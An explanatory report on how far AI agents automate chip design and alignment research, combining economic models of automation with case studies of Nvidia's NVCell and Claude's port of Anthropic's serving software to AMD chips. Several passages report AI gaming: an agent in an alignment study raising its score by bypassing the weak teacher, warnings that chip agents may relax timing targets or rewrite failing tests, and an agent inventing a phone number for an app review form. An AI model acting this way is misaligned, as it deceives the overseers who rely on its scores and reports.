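# AI automation of skilled technical work: the evidence from chip design and alignment research

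## The work in question: what chip designers and alignment researchers do

Automating skilled technical work means using AI models for engineering and research that used to need trained specialists. Most of this automation relies on agents, which are AI models that work towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a code editor, a simulator or a web search, and choosing each step based on the last result. Much of the evidence from 2026 comes from chip design and from alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend.

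In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that a team of agents running Claude, Anthropic's AI model, outscored two human researchers on an open alignment problem. In July, an Anthropic executive described how one engineer had connected a rack of AMD's AI chips to Claude, told it to bring the machine into use and left for the weekend, according to Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era* (2026). Such cases may be part of a broad shift of skilled engineering to AI, or they may be isolated successes on work that happened to suit it. The answer depends partly on what the work consists of and how much of it these cases cover.

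### Steps, tasks, projects and occupations

People use "automation" for units of work of very different sizes. A step is one action within a piece of work. A task is a piece of work with a clear start and end, which one person could hand to another. A project is everything between an idea and a finished product or finding. An occupation is what an employer pays somebody to do year after year. It includes many tasks across many projects, as well as choosing among them, dealing with colleagues and answering for the result.

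| Unit | In chip design | In alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| Step | Write the code for one adder | Train a model once with a new method |
| Task | Show that one block of the chip works as specified | Find a method that raises a given score |
| Project | Take a processor from specification to working silicon | Take a study from a vague worry to a result others can rely on |
| Occupation | Verification engineer | Alignment researcher |

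Reports of automation usually concern a single step or task. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, looked at what the makers of chip design software say about their own agents. One of them, Synopsys, reported a speedup of up to fifty times in a selected workflow that ends in validated circuit code. Wang objects that vendors define the task differently and compare against different baselines, and that none of their figures measures how much sooner a whole chip is finished. If the Synopsys workflow made up a tenth of a project, speeding it up fiftyfold would shorten the project by just under a tenth. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which *Design Conductor* (2026), a paper on an agent system for chip design, uses to argue that agents must cover the entire process to make a large difference.

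The AMD weekend was a bounded task. In November, Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding* that, according to Anthropic, onboarding that type of chip took about three days, compared with up to twelve months. The three days covered only one model's prompt processing, the phase in which a model reads its input before it writes anything.

### How much a person still does

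The size of the unit does not determine who is in charge of it. With assistance, a person does the work and the AI makes suggestions. With delegation and review, the AI does a whole task and a person checks the result before anyone relies on it. In the third arrangement, no person is involved between requesting the work and using the result.

*The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (Zang, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar scale for electronic design automation (EDA), the software engineers use to design chips. At L0, people lay out the chip by hand. At L1, algorithms solve sub-problems that people set. At L2, AI predicts and advises but executes nothing. At L3, agents split up a task, write the scripts and run the design tools while a person monitors. At L4, a person states only the intent. Zang, Song and colleagues placed the 2025 frontier at L3, and knew of no agent based on a language model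 that had taken an industrial-grade chip to manufacture without human involvement.

The word "autonomous" tends to describe only the middle of a run, leaving out what people do at the start and end. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) presents four designs that its agents produced autonomously. For the largest, a person first wrote roughly a page of instructions specifying the target device, the clock rate and the kinds of error the circuit could ignore. For two others, the person came back later with a new target. People delegated a great deal of work to the agents but still gave them instructions and targets. For Wang, the important point is the end, when a responsible reviewer can accept the change. An agent that produces candidates faster than engineers can inspect them may even reduce the number of changes accepted.

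### From architecture to working silicon

Krishna and colleagues estimate that a new leading-edge chip costs more than $400 million and takes a team of hundreds 18 to 36 months, typically starting from an existing design. According to *Design Conductor*, each main stage can take as much labour as a major software project. *Reasoning Across Scales* (2026), a paper on teaching chip design, lists the stages in a table but notes that they have no fixed timetable, because they overlap and engineers go back and forth between them.

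Architects first decide what the chip has to do, which blocks it consists of, how data moves among them, and the targets for speed, power and area. Designers then write register-transfer level (RTL) code, the text description of the circuit from which later tools produce the layout. RTL looks like a computer program, but it describes many things happening at once. To write it, designers also have to make decisions that the specification left open. Wang gives the example of the instruction "preserve throughput", which can mean one transfer in every clock cycle, an average rate under bursts of traffic, or a guaranteed delay when the receiving side stalls. An AI assistant can pick one reading, write the circuit for it and then write tests that confirm the same reading.

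Verification means showing, before manufacture, that the circuit does what its specification says. Verification engineers write testbenches, programs that feed inputs to a simulated circuit and compare the outputs with the expected ones. They also state properties that must always hold, and track how much of the design their tests have exercised. This stage takes the most time. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey of 604 engineers, puts it at roughly half of project time, and Zang and colleagues put it at over 60% of the design cycle. There is no definite point at which verification is complete, because a passing simulation shows only that the circuit worked on the cases tested. *Bringing Chip Tapeout Into University Education* (2026) describes a course in which students test their own block, then simulate the complete chip, then try it on an FPGA (a chip whose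 circuits the user can reconfigure), because a block that passes alone may still fail when combined with the others.

Physical layout turns the RTL into geometry. *AutoEDA* (2025) describes the sequence. Synthesis software first translates the code into a network of logic gates and maps them onto a standard cell library, the set of a few thousand small circuit layouts from which engineers assemble a digital chip. Floorplanning arranges the large blocks, placement gives every gate an exact position, clock tree synthesis distributes the timing signal, and routing draws the metal connections. Physical design engineers guide the tools and repeat placement and routing many times. *VeriLoC* (2025) reports that one full pass through the tools takes months even for large teams. Late code changes are disruptive at this stage. Wang notes that altering a single line can disturb placement and timing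 over a wide area if the line concerns a control signal that feeds many parts of the chip.

Tape-out is the point at which the finished design goes to the manufacturer. UC Berkeley's *Design Schedule Milestones*, a course timetable, shows the steps before tape-out on a small scale. The students freeze their RTL a few weeks before they finish the layouts of the blocks. Once those layouts are finished, they may edit only the top level. The wafers come back months later. In the meantime, the manufacturer makes masks (the templates used to print the circuit onto silicon), runs the wafers through the factory and has the chips packaged. Engineers then start up the first samples on a test board, a stage known as bring-up.

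An error found at that point sends the design back through much of this process. Engineers can't patch a circuit as they would a program, although software can sometimes work around a fault. Krishna and colleagues estimate that a set of masks for TSMC's 2-nanometre N2 process costs more than $30 million. Each revision needs at least some new masks, another factory run and new packaging. This takes a few months, according to a 2022 article by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis about Intel's Sapphire Rapids processor, which had by then gone through twelve revisions and still wasn't ready for volume shipment.

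*Design Conductor* concludes that fixing a bug in production is not an option. Most companies pay for at least one more round of manufacturing. Harry Foster of Siemens EDA reported in *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) that only 5% of respondents on custom chips had first-silicon success, meaning a first manufactured version good enough for production. The figure was 14.4% in 2024 and had long been around 30% before that, as Foster told Semiconductor Engineering in *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*. These figures are self-reported, and the 5% represents only sixteen of the 320 respondents on custom chips. Siemens EDA also changed its recruitment method in 2024, which weakens comparison with earlier years. Even so, the decline is hard to dismiss. Foster declines to name a single cause, but Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* notes that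 a product can fail when hardware, firmware and real workloads are combined, even if every block passes its checks and the software starts up in emulation.

A working chip is of little use without software. AI chips need compilers, which translate programs into the chip's instructions, and kernels, which are small, heavily tuned programs that each perform one basic computation, such as multiplying two matrices. AMD's version is called ROCm, and widely used frameworks such as PyTorch and vLLM run on top of it (AMD, 2026). Compiler and kernel engineers write most of this software and keep revising it long after the chip has shipped.

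### Two things called porting

Porting means adapting existing software to run on a different chip, or adapting an existing circuit design to a different manufacturing process. People debating AI and chips use the word for both jobs, though the two have little in common.

The first is moving, or porting, a standard cell library to a new manufacturing process. Each process has its own rules for how narrow a wire may be and how close two shapes may lie, and its transistors behave differently, so layout engineers redraw the cells and measure their speed and power again. Nvidia has used AI for this kind of porting on its own cell library. The ported cells are building blocks that somebody still has to use to design a chip, and a fault in one cell recurs wherever that cell appears and goes into the masks.

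The AMD weekend is an example of the other kind of work, moving AI software to another maker's chip without changing any circuits. 李's *一周末打通AMD全套适配*, an article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes the usual procedure, in which many engineers adapt the low-level operations by hand, tune them for speed and check that the system stays stable. This can take months or even years. Moving between chips from the same maker can also require this work. AMD's MI455X has a completely different instruction set from its MI355X (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026, *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?*), so the two need separate kernels and testing. A mistake is less serious here than in a cell library, since engineers can replace a bad kernel with an update.

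Both jobs are promising for agents because whoever does the port can compare the new version against one that already works. The architect of a new chip has no working version to compare against.

### How an alignment project runs

Alignment projects also have recognisable stages, though they follow no standard sequence and don't end in manufacturing. A researcher first chooses a problem. Wen and colleagues say that the field has far more promising directions than people to pursue them, and that every hour spent on a well-specified problem is an hour not spent on the vaguer, riskier ones that most need human judgement.

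Then the researcher has to decide how to measure progress, which is often the hard part. One worry, for example, is that people will one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Nobody can test that directly, so Wen and colleagues used a stand-in: a weak model teaches a stronger one, and the score reflects how far the stronger model surpasses the weak one. Before anyone proposed a method, the researchers needed two models that differed clearly in capability but were small enough that one training run took under two hours. They also needed test questions without patterns that would give the answers away.

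Their problem is what they call outcome-gradable, meaning that a program can score the result cheaply and without expert judgement. In the mathematics version, the strong model learns from the weak one to tell right answers from wrong ones, and a program compares its verdicts with an answer key. Other failures already have tests. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, points to public benchmarks for deception and for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Much of the field has no such tests. For example, there is no answer key for whether a research project is well scoped, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) acknowledges that most alignment problems are not as neat as the one Anthropic gave its agents.

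Once researchers have a measure, they repeatedly propose a method, test it, and adjust it based on the score. The two human researchers in the study spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. The agents took over this part of the work.

The remaining task is to judge whether the result means anything. A gain may be noise, or may hold only for the data and small models used in the experiment. A method can also pass every test without addressing the original concern, because the tests measure only a proxy for it. Anthropic notes in its work on measurable failures that its evaluations are only proxies for real-world misalignment.

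Agents can also raise a score without doing the work it is meant to measure, which is called reward hacking. In the mathematics test, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, so it bypassed the weak teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer every time. This raised the score but showed nothing about how to supervise a stronger model. Anthropic detected this and disqualified the entry, but none of the researchers had predicted the hacks that their agents found. In chip design, Wang warns, an agent that has to meet a timing target can relax the clock or rewrite a failing test until the circuit passes. Wang therefore wants to prevent agents from changing the acceptance criteria.

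How much time delegation saves therefore depends on how long checking takes, which differs greatly between the two fields. Chip teams already spend about half their time on verification. Wen and colleagues found that understanding and verifying their agents' solutions took far less time than inventing them would have, though they expect this to become harder as the ideas grow stranger.

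## What economic theory predicts, and six tests for a trend

Economists have long studied what a firm gains when machines take over part of its work. Their models explain why a project can take almost as long as before even when an agent does part of the work very quickly. They also suggest what to measure to tell a broad shift from isolated successes.

### The task model

In the task model, a firm makes its product by completing many tasks, and it gives each one to people or to machines, whichever do it more cheaply. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, write the condition for giving a task to machines as

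ψk / r ≥ ψl / w

Here ψk is how much of the task one unit of machinery completes and r is what that unit costs, while ψl and w are the same quantities for a worker. A machine can meet this condition and still be slower than a person. If an engineer costs $100 an hour and writes one test an hour, each test costs $100. If an agent costs $10 an hour and takes five hours per test, each test costs $50.

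Automation can raise or lower the demand for workers. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) explain that it displaces workers when machines take over tasks that people used to do. But it also raises productivity, which makes the product cheaper, so firms may sell more of it and need more people for the tasks that remain. New tasks also appear in which people have the advantage, which they call the reinstatement effect. Automation by itself always lowers labour's share of the value a firm adds, and it can lower the demand for labour even while productivity rises. They attribute three decades of slower US employment growth to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, together with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. The number of employed chip engineers is therefore a poor measure of how much of the design work agents can do, because it could rise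 even while agents took over half the tasks.

Most of the gain from automating a task also comes after the switch. A firm switches when machines cost about as much as people, so it saves almost nothing at first. The savings grow because machines improve faster than people do, by at least 3 percentage points a year on Jones and Tonetti's estimates for the US. They calculate that if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, US private business would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. The exact figure deserves little weight, because they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms had automated in each year, a measurement they themselves call heroic. The mechanism is still relevant to agents, since a port that barely pays for itself today could save much more after two more generations of models.

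### Why a hundredfold gain can change a project little

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and agents take over work that used to fill 40 of them, doing it a hundred times as fast. Those 40 days shrink to less than half a day. The other 60 remain, so the project takes 60.4 days. Amdahl's law gives the general formula:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

where f is the share of the original time that the agents take over and s is how many times faster they do it. With f = 0.4 and s = 100, the result is about 1.66. Even infinitely fast agents would only raise it to 1.67. A mere tenfold gain on the same 40 days already gives 1.56, so most of the improvement from tenfold to hundredfold is wasted. Widening the coverage does far more. Agents that do 80 of the 100 days' work only five times as fast cut the project to 36 days, a speed-up of nearly 2.8.

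The formula leaves out the work that automation creates. If people in the first example spend 15 days checking and repairing the agents' output, the project takes 75.4 days and the speed-up falls to 1.33.

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that happens to show the effect in an extreme form. The researchers asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent built and submitted the app in about 45 minutes, and Apple's decision came ten days later. Even if the agent had worked instantly, the app would have been published less than an hour sooner.

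Amdahl's law assumes that steps run one after another. In chip projects they overlap, so speeding up a stage that nobody was waiting for may save labour without making tape-out earlier. The law also assumes that people keep doing the same work. A team whose simulations run much faster might instead compare fifty designs and produce a better chip on the same date.

### O-rings and weak links

A slow step delays the others, but a bad one can make them worthless. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named his model after the component that malfunctioned in the cold and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of other parts. In the model, each task has a quality q, the share of the product's full value that one can expect to survive after somebody has done that task. The qualities multiply:

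expected value ∝ q1 × q2 × … × qn

If each of ten tasks is done at a quality of 0.95, the product has about 60% of its full value on average. Perfecting one task raises this to only 63%, while improving all ten to 0.99 raises it to 90%.

Kremer assumes that quantity can't substitute for quality, so two mediocre chefs can't replace a good one. AI agents weaken this assumption only where a reliable test exists, because a firm can then run a thousand mediocre attempts and keep the one that passes.

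In a version of the model where tasks are done in sequence, Kremer shows that the most skilled workers end up at the later stages, because a mistake there destroys more finished work. He gives the example of Rembrandt, who let assistants prepare the canvas and paint most of a figure but painted the face and hands himself. By the same reasoning, chip companies should be slowest to hand over to AI the final decisions before tape-out.

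Charles Jones uses the term "weak links" for tasks that limit the whole because nothing else can make up for them. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the quantities of the different tasks combine as

Y = (Σ Yi^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)), with σ < 1

The number σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is one half, the formula reduces to Y = 1/(1/Y1 + 1/Y2 + …). Two tasks with an output of 10 each then give a total of 5. If the output of one task grows a hundredfold, the total rises to 9.9, and it can never exceed 10, the output of the unchanged task. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives an example from research: computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

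Automation can benefit workers who do the weak-link tasks. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) model a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends more time on the rest and does them better, which makes automating them less attractive. Labour income can rise because the remaining tasks now determine the value of a larger output. They conclude that indices that average the AI exposure of a job's tasks will overstate how many workers AI displaces.

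The theory is persuasive about what a weak link does to a project, but much less so about how long the weak link will last. Choosing hypotheses, for example, would stop being a weak link if agents learned to do it next year. Jones and Tonetti's forecasts are very sensitive to the pace of automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, but if the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes explode around 2060. Their fastest scenario has growth of 13% in 2040, whereas Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts at least 30% because its author expects automation to come sooner. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) gives a reason why weak links might last. In its model, firms automate tasks by accumulating data about them, and the share left to people shrinks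 ever more slowly, even if machines eventually do everything.

### Does cheap checking decide what goes first?

Many AI researchers expect the order in which skilled tasks are automated to depend more on how easy the results are to check than on how hard the tasks are. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei points out that some solutions, such as a completed sudoku, are far easier to check than to find. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. A task is most verifiable when people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, and the check closely tracks real quality and ranks solutions instead of just passing or failing them. The AI researcher Karpathy similarly argued in November 2025 that a model can practise a task if it can start afresh, make many attempts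 and receive an automatic reward for each.

Practice matters because of reinforcement learning, the training method in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever scored well. An easy check also helps after training, because the model can test its own work and try again without waiting for a person, and the person can accept the result quickly. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, note that AI first caught on where people can judge the output in seconds, such as chat, images and short pieces of code.

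The effort of checking also affects how much work a firm hands to AI at once. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a sequence of steps. When AI does several steps in a row, a person checks only the last output, however long the chain is. The researchers assume that checking a report takes the same effort whether AI only wrote it or also ran the analysis behind it. A firm may therefore give AI a step that a person does better, to avoid a check partway through. The researchers found that the steps people already give to AI tend to be adjacent, although they had to generate part of their data on the order of steps with a language model. Their assumption about checking fits a short report better than a chip, because an agent that misreads a chip's specification can repeat the mistake in its own tests.

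*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) tries to rank all work by how well it suits reinforcement learning. Language models scored 17,951 tasks from a US database of occupations on eight properties, including how one can check the result and whether software can simulate the setting. Computer and mathematical occupations scored highest, averaging 56 out of 100. Chief executives scored lower than they do on other measures of exposure to AI, and power plant operators scored higher. The eight scores mostly rise and fall together, so the ranking can't show that being able to check the result is the property that matters.

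*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) offers a rival to the checking argument but gives a similar answer for engineers. It builds on Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines do poorly at things people find easy, such as moving about, and well at things people find hard. The index ranks science and engineering among the most exposed fields, but also management, where success is hard to score. Successes in kernel writing fit both accounts. Telling them apart would require evidence from work that is purely mental and has no easy check, such as choosing a chip's architecture or an alignment problem worth studying.

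The most serious objection to the checking argument is that people can make work easier to check. Wei acknowledges that an answer key or a thorough set of tests, prepared once, makes every later check easy. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink count written grading rubrics and AI judges as means of verification, and Catalini and colleagues expect AI to turn more unmeasured work into data. If so, the checking argument predicts only which work will be automated first, based on how hard it is to check today, and the range of work that can be automated will keep growing as companies invest in tests. AI judges are a doubtful way to extend that range, since Catalini and colleagues warn that they may share the blind spots of the system they judge.

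Firms may also deploy work without checking it. Catalini and colleagues argue that this can be rational for a company that keeps the gains while others bear part of the risk. The argument is plausible for software that engineers can update the next day, but much less so for a chip, where the company that skips the check pays for new masks if the design is wrong. Expensive checking should therefore hold back automation most where the company that makes a mistake also pays for it.

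### What a list of successes leaves out

Suppose 20 chip companies each ask an agent to port a cell library over a weekend. Eighteen of the ports succeed, and those 18 companies announce it. Now suppose 400 companies try, 18 succeed, and the same 18 announcements appear. The success rate is 90% in the first case and 4.5% in the second. Readers can't work out the success rate from the announcements, however many there are, unless they also know the number of attempts.

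This is a selection effect, because how a case turned out affects whether it reaches the public. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) expect the same effect in AI companies' reports on automating their own research and development. Companies with strong results will probably publish them for marketing and recruiting, while weak results may go unreported.

Selection can also happen within one team. An agent that succeeds in 5% of independent attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in fifty (1 − 0.95^50), so a single success is good evidence that the agent can do a task but poor evidence of how often it will. Such an agent is useful if a program can pick out the good attempt, but probably not if an expert has to read all fifty. For this reason Kapoor and colleagues want evaluators to report measures such as the success rate per dollar spent alongside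 their best result. They still defend publishing single successes, because what an agent can do only under favourable conditions today may soon be common.

### Six tests

The models and the problem of selection suggest six questions to ask of the evidence.

1. Do the reports count failures? In a broad shift, teams that choose their tasks in advance and report every attempt would find high success rates, rising with each generation of models. If the successes are isolated, long lists of announcements will sit alongside low rates, or rates that are high on only a few kinds of task. The count should show which runs a person had to rescue. Companies can keep such records: according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), OpenAI has reported success rates and the human interventions required for tasks of different estimated lengths.

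2. Does the result repeat for other teams and on new problems? The people who build an agent know which tasks suit it and how to word them. Kapoor and colleagues found that accounts of long agent runs often come only from the people who ran them. A trend would mean similar results for ordinary teams, including on problems that appeared after the model's training. An isolated success would fade when the team or the problem changed. It might still be worth having. Wei notes that AlphaEvolve, Google's system for improving solutions against a score, can "overfit" to a single unsolved problem without harm, since the answer to that problem is all anyone wants. A finished port is valuable in the same way, whether or not the next one works.

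3. Does it survive the move to production? By then customers are running the kernel, or the manufacturer is printing the circuit, or a laboratory is training its main models with the new method. If there is a trend, engineers will keep the agents' work in use and find no more faults in it than in comparable human work. Isolated successes will remain demonstrations, or engineers will quietly rewrite them. Getting past a gatekeeper is not enough. Apple approved the app from Kapoor and colleagues' experiment although its sound switch did nothing and the agent had made up a phone number for the review form. Since firms may also deploy work that nobody has checked, Chan and colleagues propose tracking what proportion of AI-generated work has defects, sorted by how much oversight it received.

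4. Does the whole project get faster, or only a step? The clock should run from the specification to a result that somebody accepts, with checking and repairs included. A trend would shorten that total. With isolated successes, one stage shrinks and work piles up in front of the next, much as coding activity has grown faster than software releases. A lack of overall speed-up today is weaker evidence against a trend than it looks, however. In Demirer and colleagues' model, better AI changes little until it is reliable enough for a longer chain of steps, and then the firm reorganises the work all at once.

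5. Does success reach work that has no automatic score? If cheap checking sets a lasting limit, successes will stay bunched around tests, benchmarks and reference versions, and the unscored tasks will become the weak links. A broad shift would also include architecture, the interpretation of vague specifications and the choice of research problems. Testing this is slow, because experts have to judge the work, preferably without knowing who or what produced it. There are early hints that agents can help with choosing problems. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better, sometimes outperforming human experts. But "better" there meant a higher benchmark score, so the experiment covered only ideas that a program could grade.

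6. Does human labour per project fall over successive projects? This means counting everyone's hours, including those of the people who write the instructions and review the output. Under a trend, the hours would keep falling from one comparable project to the next. An isolated success would produce one unusually lean project before the hours returned to their old level, or would merely move them from design to checking. Chan and colleagues suggest recording how researchers divide their time, how many of them a company employs, and what share of its research spending goes on computing. Headcount can mislead if one looks at it alone. A company whose 100 engineers used to complete two chips a year and now complete five has cut its labour per chip from 50 engineer-years to 20 without dismissing anybody. The projects must also be of similar difficulty, since a team with better tools may use them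 to attempt a more complicated chip.

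## Case reports: porting circuits and software to new chips

Two of the best-known cases of 2026 are ports. Nvidia reported that a program redraws its standard cell library in one night, and Anthropic reported that Claude got a rack of AMD chips running over a weekend. Executives gave both accounts on stage, but Nvidia has also published papers about its program, so its account is much easier to check.

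### How NVCell draws a cell

Each time Nvidia adopts a new manufacturing process, it has to port 2,500 to 3,000 standard cells. Bill Dally, the company's chief scientist, said at its GTC conference in March 2026 that this used to take eight people about ten months. Nvidia's NVCell program now does it overnight on a single GPU. Dally added that the results match or beat human designs in size, power and delay, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Not that we should be at all surprised, but Nvidia leans on AI*.

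NVCell (Ren, Fojtik and Khailany, 2021) can only lay out cells, and it is not a language model. All the cells in a library have the same height, so the aim is to make each one as narrow as possible without breaking the design rules of the manufacturing process. NVCell first places the transistors in two rows. It repeatedly swaps, flips or moves them, and scores each arrangement on its width, how hard it will be to wire and any constraints it breaks.

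NVCell then generates many candidate wirings, combines parts of the better ones and adds random changes, an approach known as a genetic algorithm. The candidates usually still break some design rules, for instance because two wires run too close together. A small neural network, which Nvidia trained by reinforcement learning, repairs these violations. It takes in the wiring of the lowest metal layer and the position of every violation, and chooses where the next piece of metal should go. A separate rule checker finds the violations that remain. The network receives a large reward when their number falls and a small penalty for every step, so training favours short repairs. Dally has compared this to learning an Atari game.

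NVCell is easier to move to a new process than some earlier programs, which needed every design rule written as an equation or inequality. It needs only a separate checker that flags rule violations. Nvidia trained the repair network on one flip-flop, a cell that stores a single bit. The network then worked on all the other cells the researchers tried, because violations form small local patterns that recur from cell to cell.

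In the 2021 test, NVCell produced clean layouts for 92% of more than 1,000 cells in an industrial library. A clean layout breaks no design rules and has the same connections as the intended circuit. About 15% of these cells were narrower than the library's own versions and fewer than 2% were wider, although the library's designers had not aimed for minimum width in every cell. Few reports of automation give a success rate that counts the failures. But this rate covers only cells that occupy a single row, because the checking program could not handle taller ones. Ren and colleagues compared only width, so Dally's statement is the only evidence for the claim about power and delay.

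### The same claim since 2021

Nvidia made much the same claim in 2021, when Dally told the Design Automation Conference that NVCell had cut months of work by a ten-person team to a couple of days, according to Merritt's *Silicon Express Lanes* on Nvidia's blog. Engineers still had to design "a few challenging cells" by hand. In 2022, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU-powered AI is creating chips with 'better than human design'*, Dally said the job used to take about ten people most of a year and now took a couple of GPUs a few days. People finished the 8% of cells that NVCell could not.

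Going from a few days to one night saves very little on a job that used to take ten months. Reducing the number of cells left for people to lay out matters far more. Nvidia's *NVCell 2* (Ho, Ho and colleagues, 2023) reports that the program produced clean layouts for 98.9% of a library of more than 1,000 cells, mainly by better predicting which arrangements it could wire. On 94 cells picked because they were hard to wire, the new version produced 87% more clean layouts than its predecessor.

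The remaining labour depends on how many cells are left and how hard they are. Suppose a library has 2,750 cells and used to take 80 person-months.

| Cells left to people | If they are as hard as the average cell | If each is five times as hard |
|---|---|---|
| 8% (220 cells) | 6.4 person-months | 32 person-months |
| 1.1% (about 30 cells) | 0.9 person-months | 4.4 person-months |

At 8%, a program that finishes almost the whole library overnight might still leave people with 40% of the original labour. The right-hand column is probably closer to the truth, because crowded wiring and intricate rules make a cell hard for people as well as for the program. In the 2026 remarks quoted by PC Gamer, Dally did not say how many cells people still finish. The table also leaves out the years Nvidia's researchers have spent developing NVCell.

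The leftover share can grow again when the process changes. A year after NVCell 2, *Large Language Model (LLM) for Standard Cell Layout Design Optimization* (2024) reported that the best automated tools still struggled with complex sequential cells, which store data. The researchers used a language model to adjust how NVCell groups the transistors in these cells, and obtained 23.5% more clean layouts than a leading automated method on a 2-nanometre process. Nvidia therefore had to keep improving NVCell as processes changed.

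Even a perfect port would save only a small part of the work on a chip. Designing a new GPU takes about 3,000 person-years, according to Dally's June 2026 talk in Singapore, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026). The old port took less than seven person-years, or about 0.2% of that. A perfect port could have a larger effect on the schedule if chip designers would otherwise have to wait ten months for their cells.

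Even with NVCell, Dally considers Nvidia "a long way" from AI that designs chips without human input, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job*. He would like to ask for a new GPU and then go skiing for a couple of days, according to *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*, a newsletter article about the same conversation. Nvidia still has to emulate its designs and run experiments to verify them. The newsletter article also notes that by 2023 Nvidia had already presented all the main tools Dally described.

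### A weekend with an AMD rack

Tom Brown, Anthropic's co-founder and chief compute officer, briefly described the AMD port on 23 July 2026, during a keynote by AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su. According to the transcript, *Advancing AI 2026* (2026), AMD had supplied a rack of its MI355X chips for Anthropic to evaluate. Brown expected a lot of work, as with any new hardware. One engineer asked Claude to bring up the machine, and after a weekend Anthropic had a graph of its leading model's performance on the rack going "up and up and up". Su replied that AMD's team had been ready to help, but Anthropic had told them it didn't need any help.

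According to Shan and colleagues, Claude's task was to get Anthropic's own serving software, the programs that run Claude for users, working on AMD's chips. Anthropic already ran its models on other makers' chips, so Claude could adapt an existing system instead of inventing one. It then had to make the software faster, using a numerical measure to check whether each change had helped.

Brown gave no absolute figures, so a curve that rose all weekend may still have ended far below what the same model achieves on Nvidia's chips, especially if it started near zero. Anthropic has not published the code, the number of failed attempts or the amount of work people did on the software afterwards.

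A rising speed curve also does not show that the model's answers are right. Shan and colleagues describe a fault in one of AMD's kernels that made a DeepSeek model write fluent but wrong answers when it served few users at once. The model scored zero on a test of school mathematics until a patch in June. Anthropic may well have checked for such errors, but Brown did not mention it.

Both companies had reasons to tell the story, which advertised AMD's chips as easy to adopt and Claude as a capable engineer. The day before the keynote, AMD had announced that Anthropic would install up to two gigawatts of AMD's newer MI450-series chips and that AMD would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. AMD would also adopt Claude across its engineering teams, and the two companies would use Claude to improve AMD's software. Fierce Network counts AMD's stake among the circular financing arrangements that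 the industry relies on. But Anthropic is unlikely to have ordered so many chips if it had found them impossible to program. The order is therefore fairly good evidence that the port worked in some form, though it doesn't show how much of the work Claude did.

Some retellings went further than Brown. 0dev's *Claude Autonomously Ports AI Workloads to AMD MI355X GPUs, Bypassing CUDA Moat*, an anonymous summary, says Claude completed the port "without human code intervention" and credits a new set of AMD tools called ROCm.AI. Brown made neither claim. He described what the engineer asked for, but not who wrote which code before, during or after the weekend. It is quite possible that no human wrote any code between Friday and Monday. AMD announced ROCm.AI at the same event and planned to release it in August, so Anthropic could have had at most an early version, and Brown did not mention one.

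### Why open software helped

Brown credited the openness of AMD's platform. AMD publishes the source code of its compiler and most of its kernels. If a kernel runs slowly because the compiler ordered its instructions badly, an agent with the compiler's source code can trace the problem to the compiler and fix it there. Without that code, the agent can only rewrite the kernel in different ways and see whether any version runs faster.

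Philippe Tillet of OpenAI, who created the kernel-writing language Triton, described this advantage in the same keynote. He said the open compiler had helped OpenAI's agents learn to control even the order of individual machine instructions, and he doubted that a fully closed system would have allowed the same gains in speed. He also said that a single engineer had needed only a few days to confirm that everything worked on AMD's new Helios racks, although performance still needed improvement. That resembles Anthropic's account, but Tillet did not say whether the engineer had used an agent. OpenAI isn't neutral either, since it holds warrants for up to 10% of AMD's stock, as Fierce Network notes.

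ROCm.AI is AMD's attempt to make such work routine. AMD (2026) describes three main parts. The first is a command-line program for installing and running AI models on its chips. The second, AMD Skills, supplies coding agents such as Claude, Cursor and Codex with AMD's own advice. The third, Hyperloom, measures where a model spends its time, has agents rewrite the slow kernels and tests the results. In a demonstration at the keynote, ROCm.AI increased one model's output per second by 38%.

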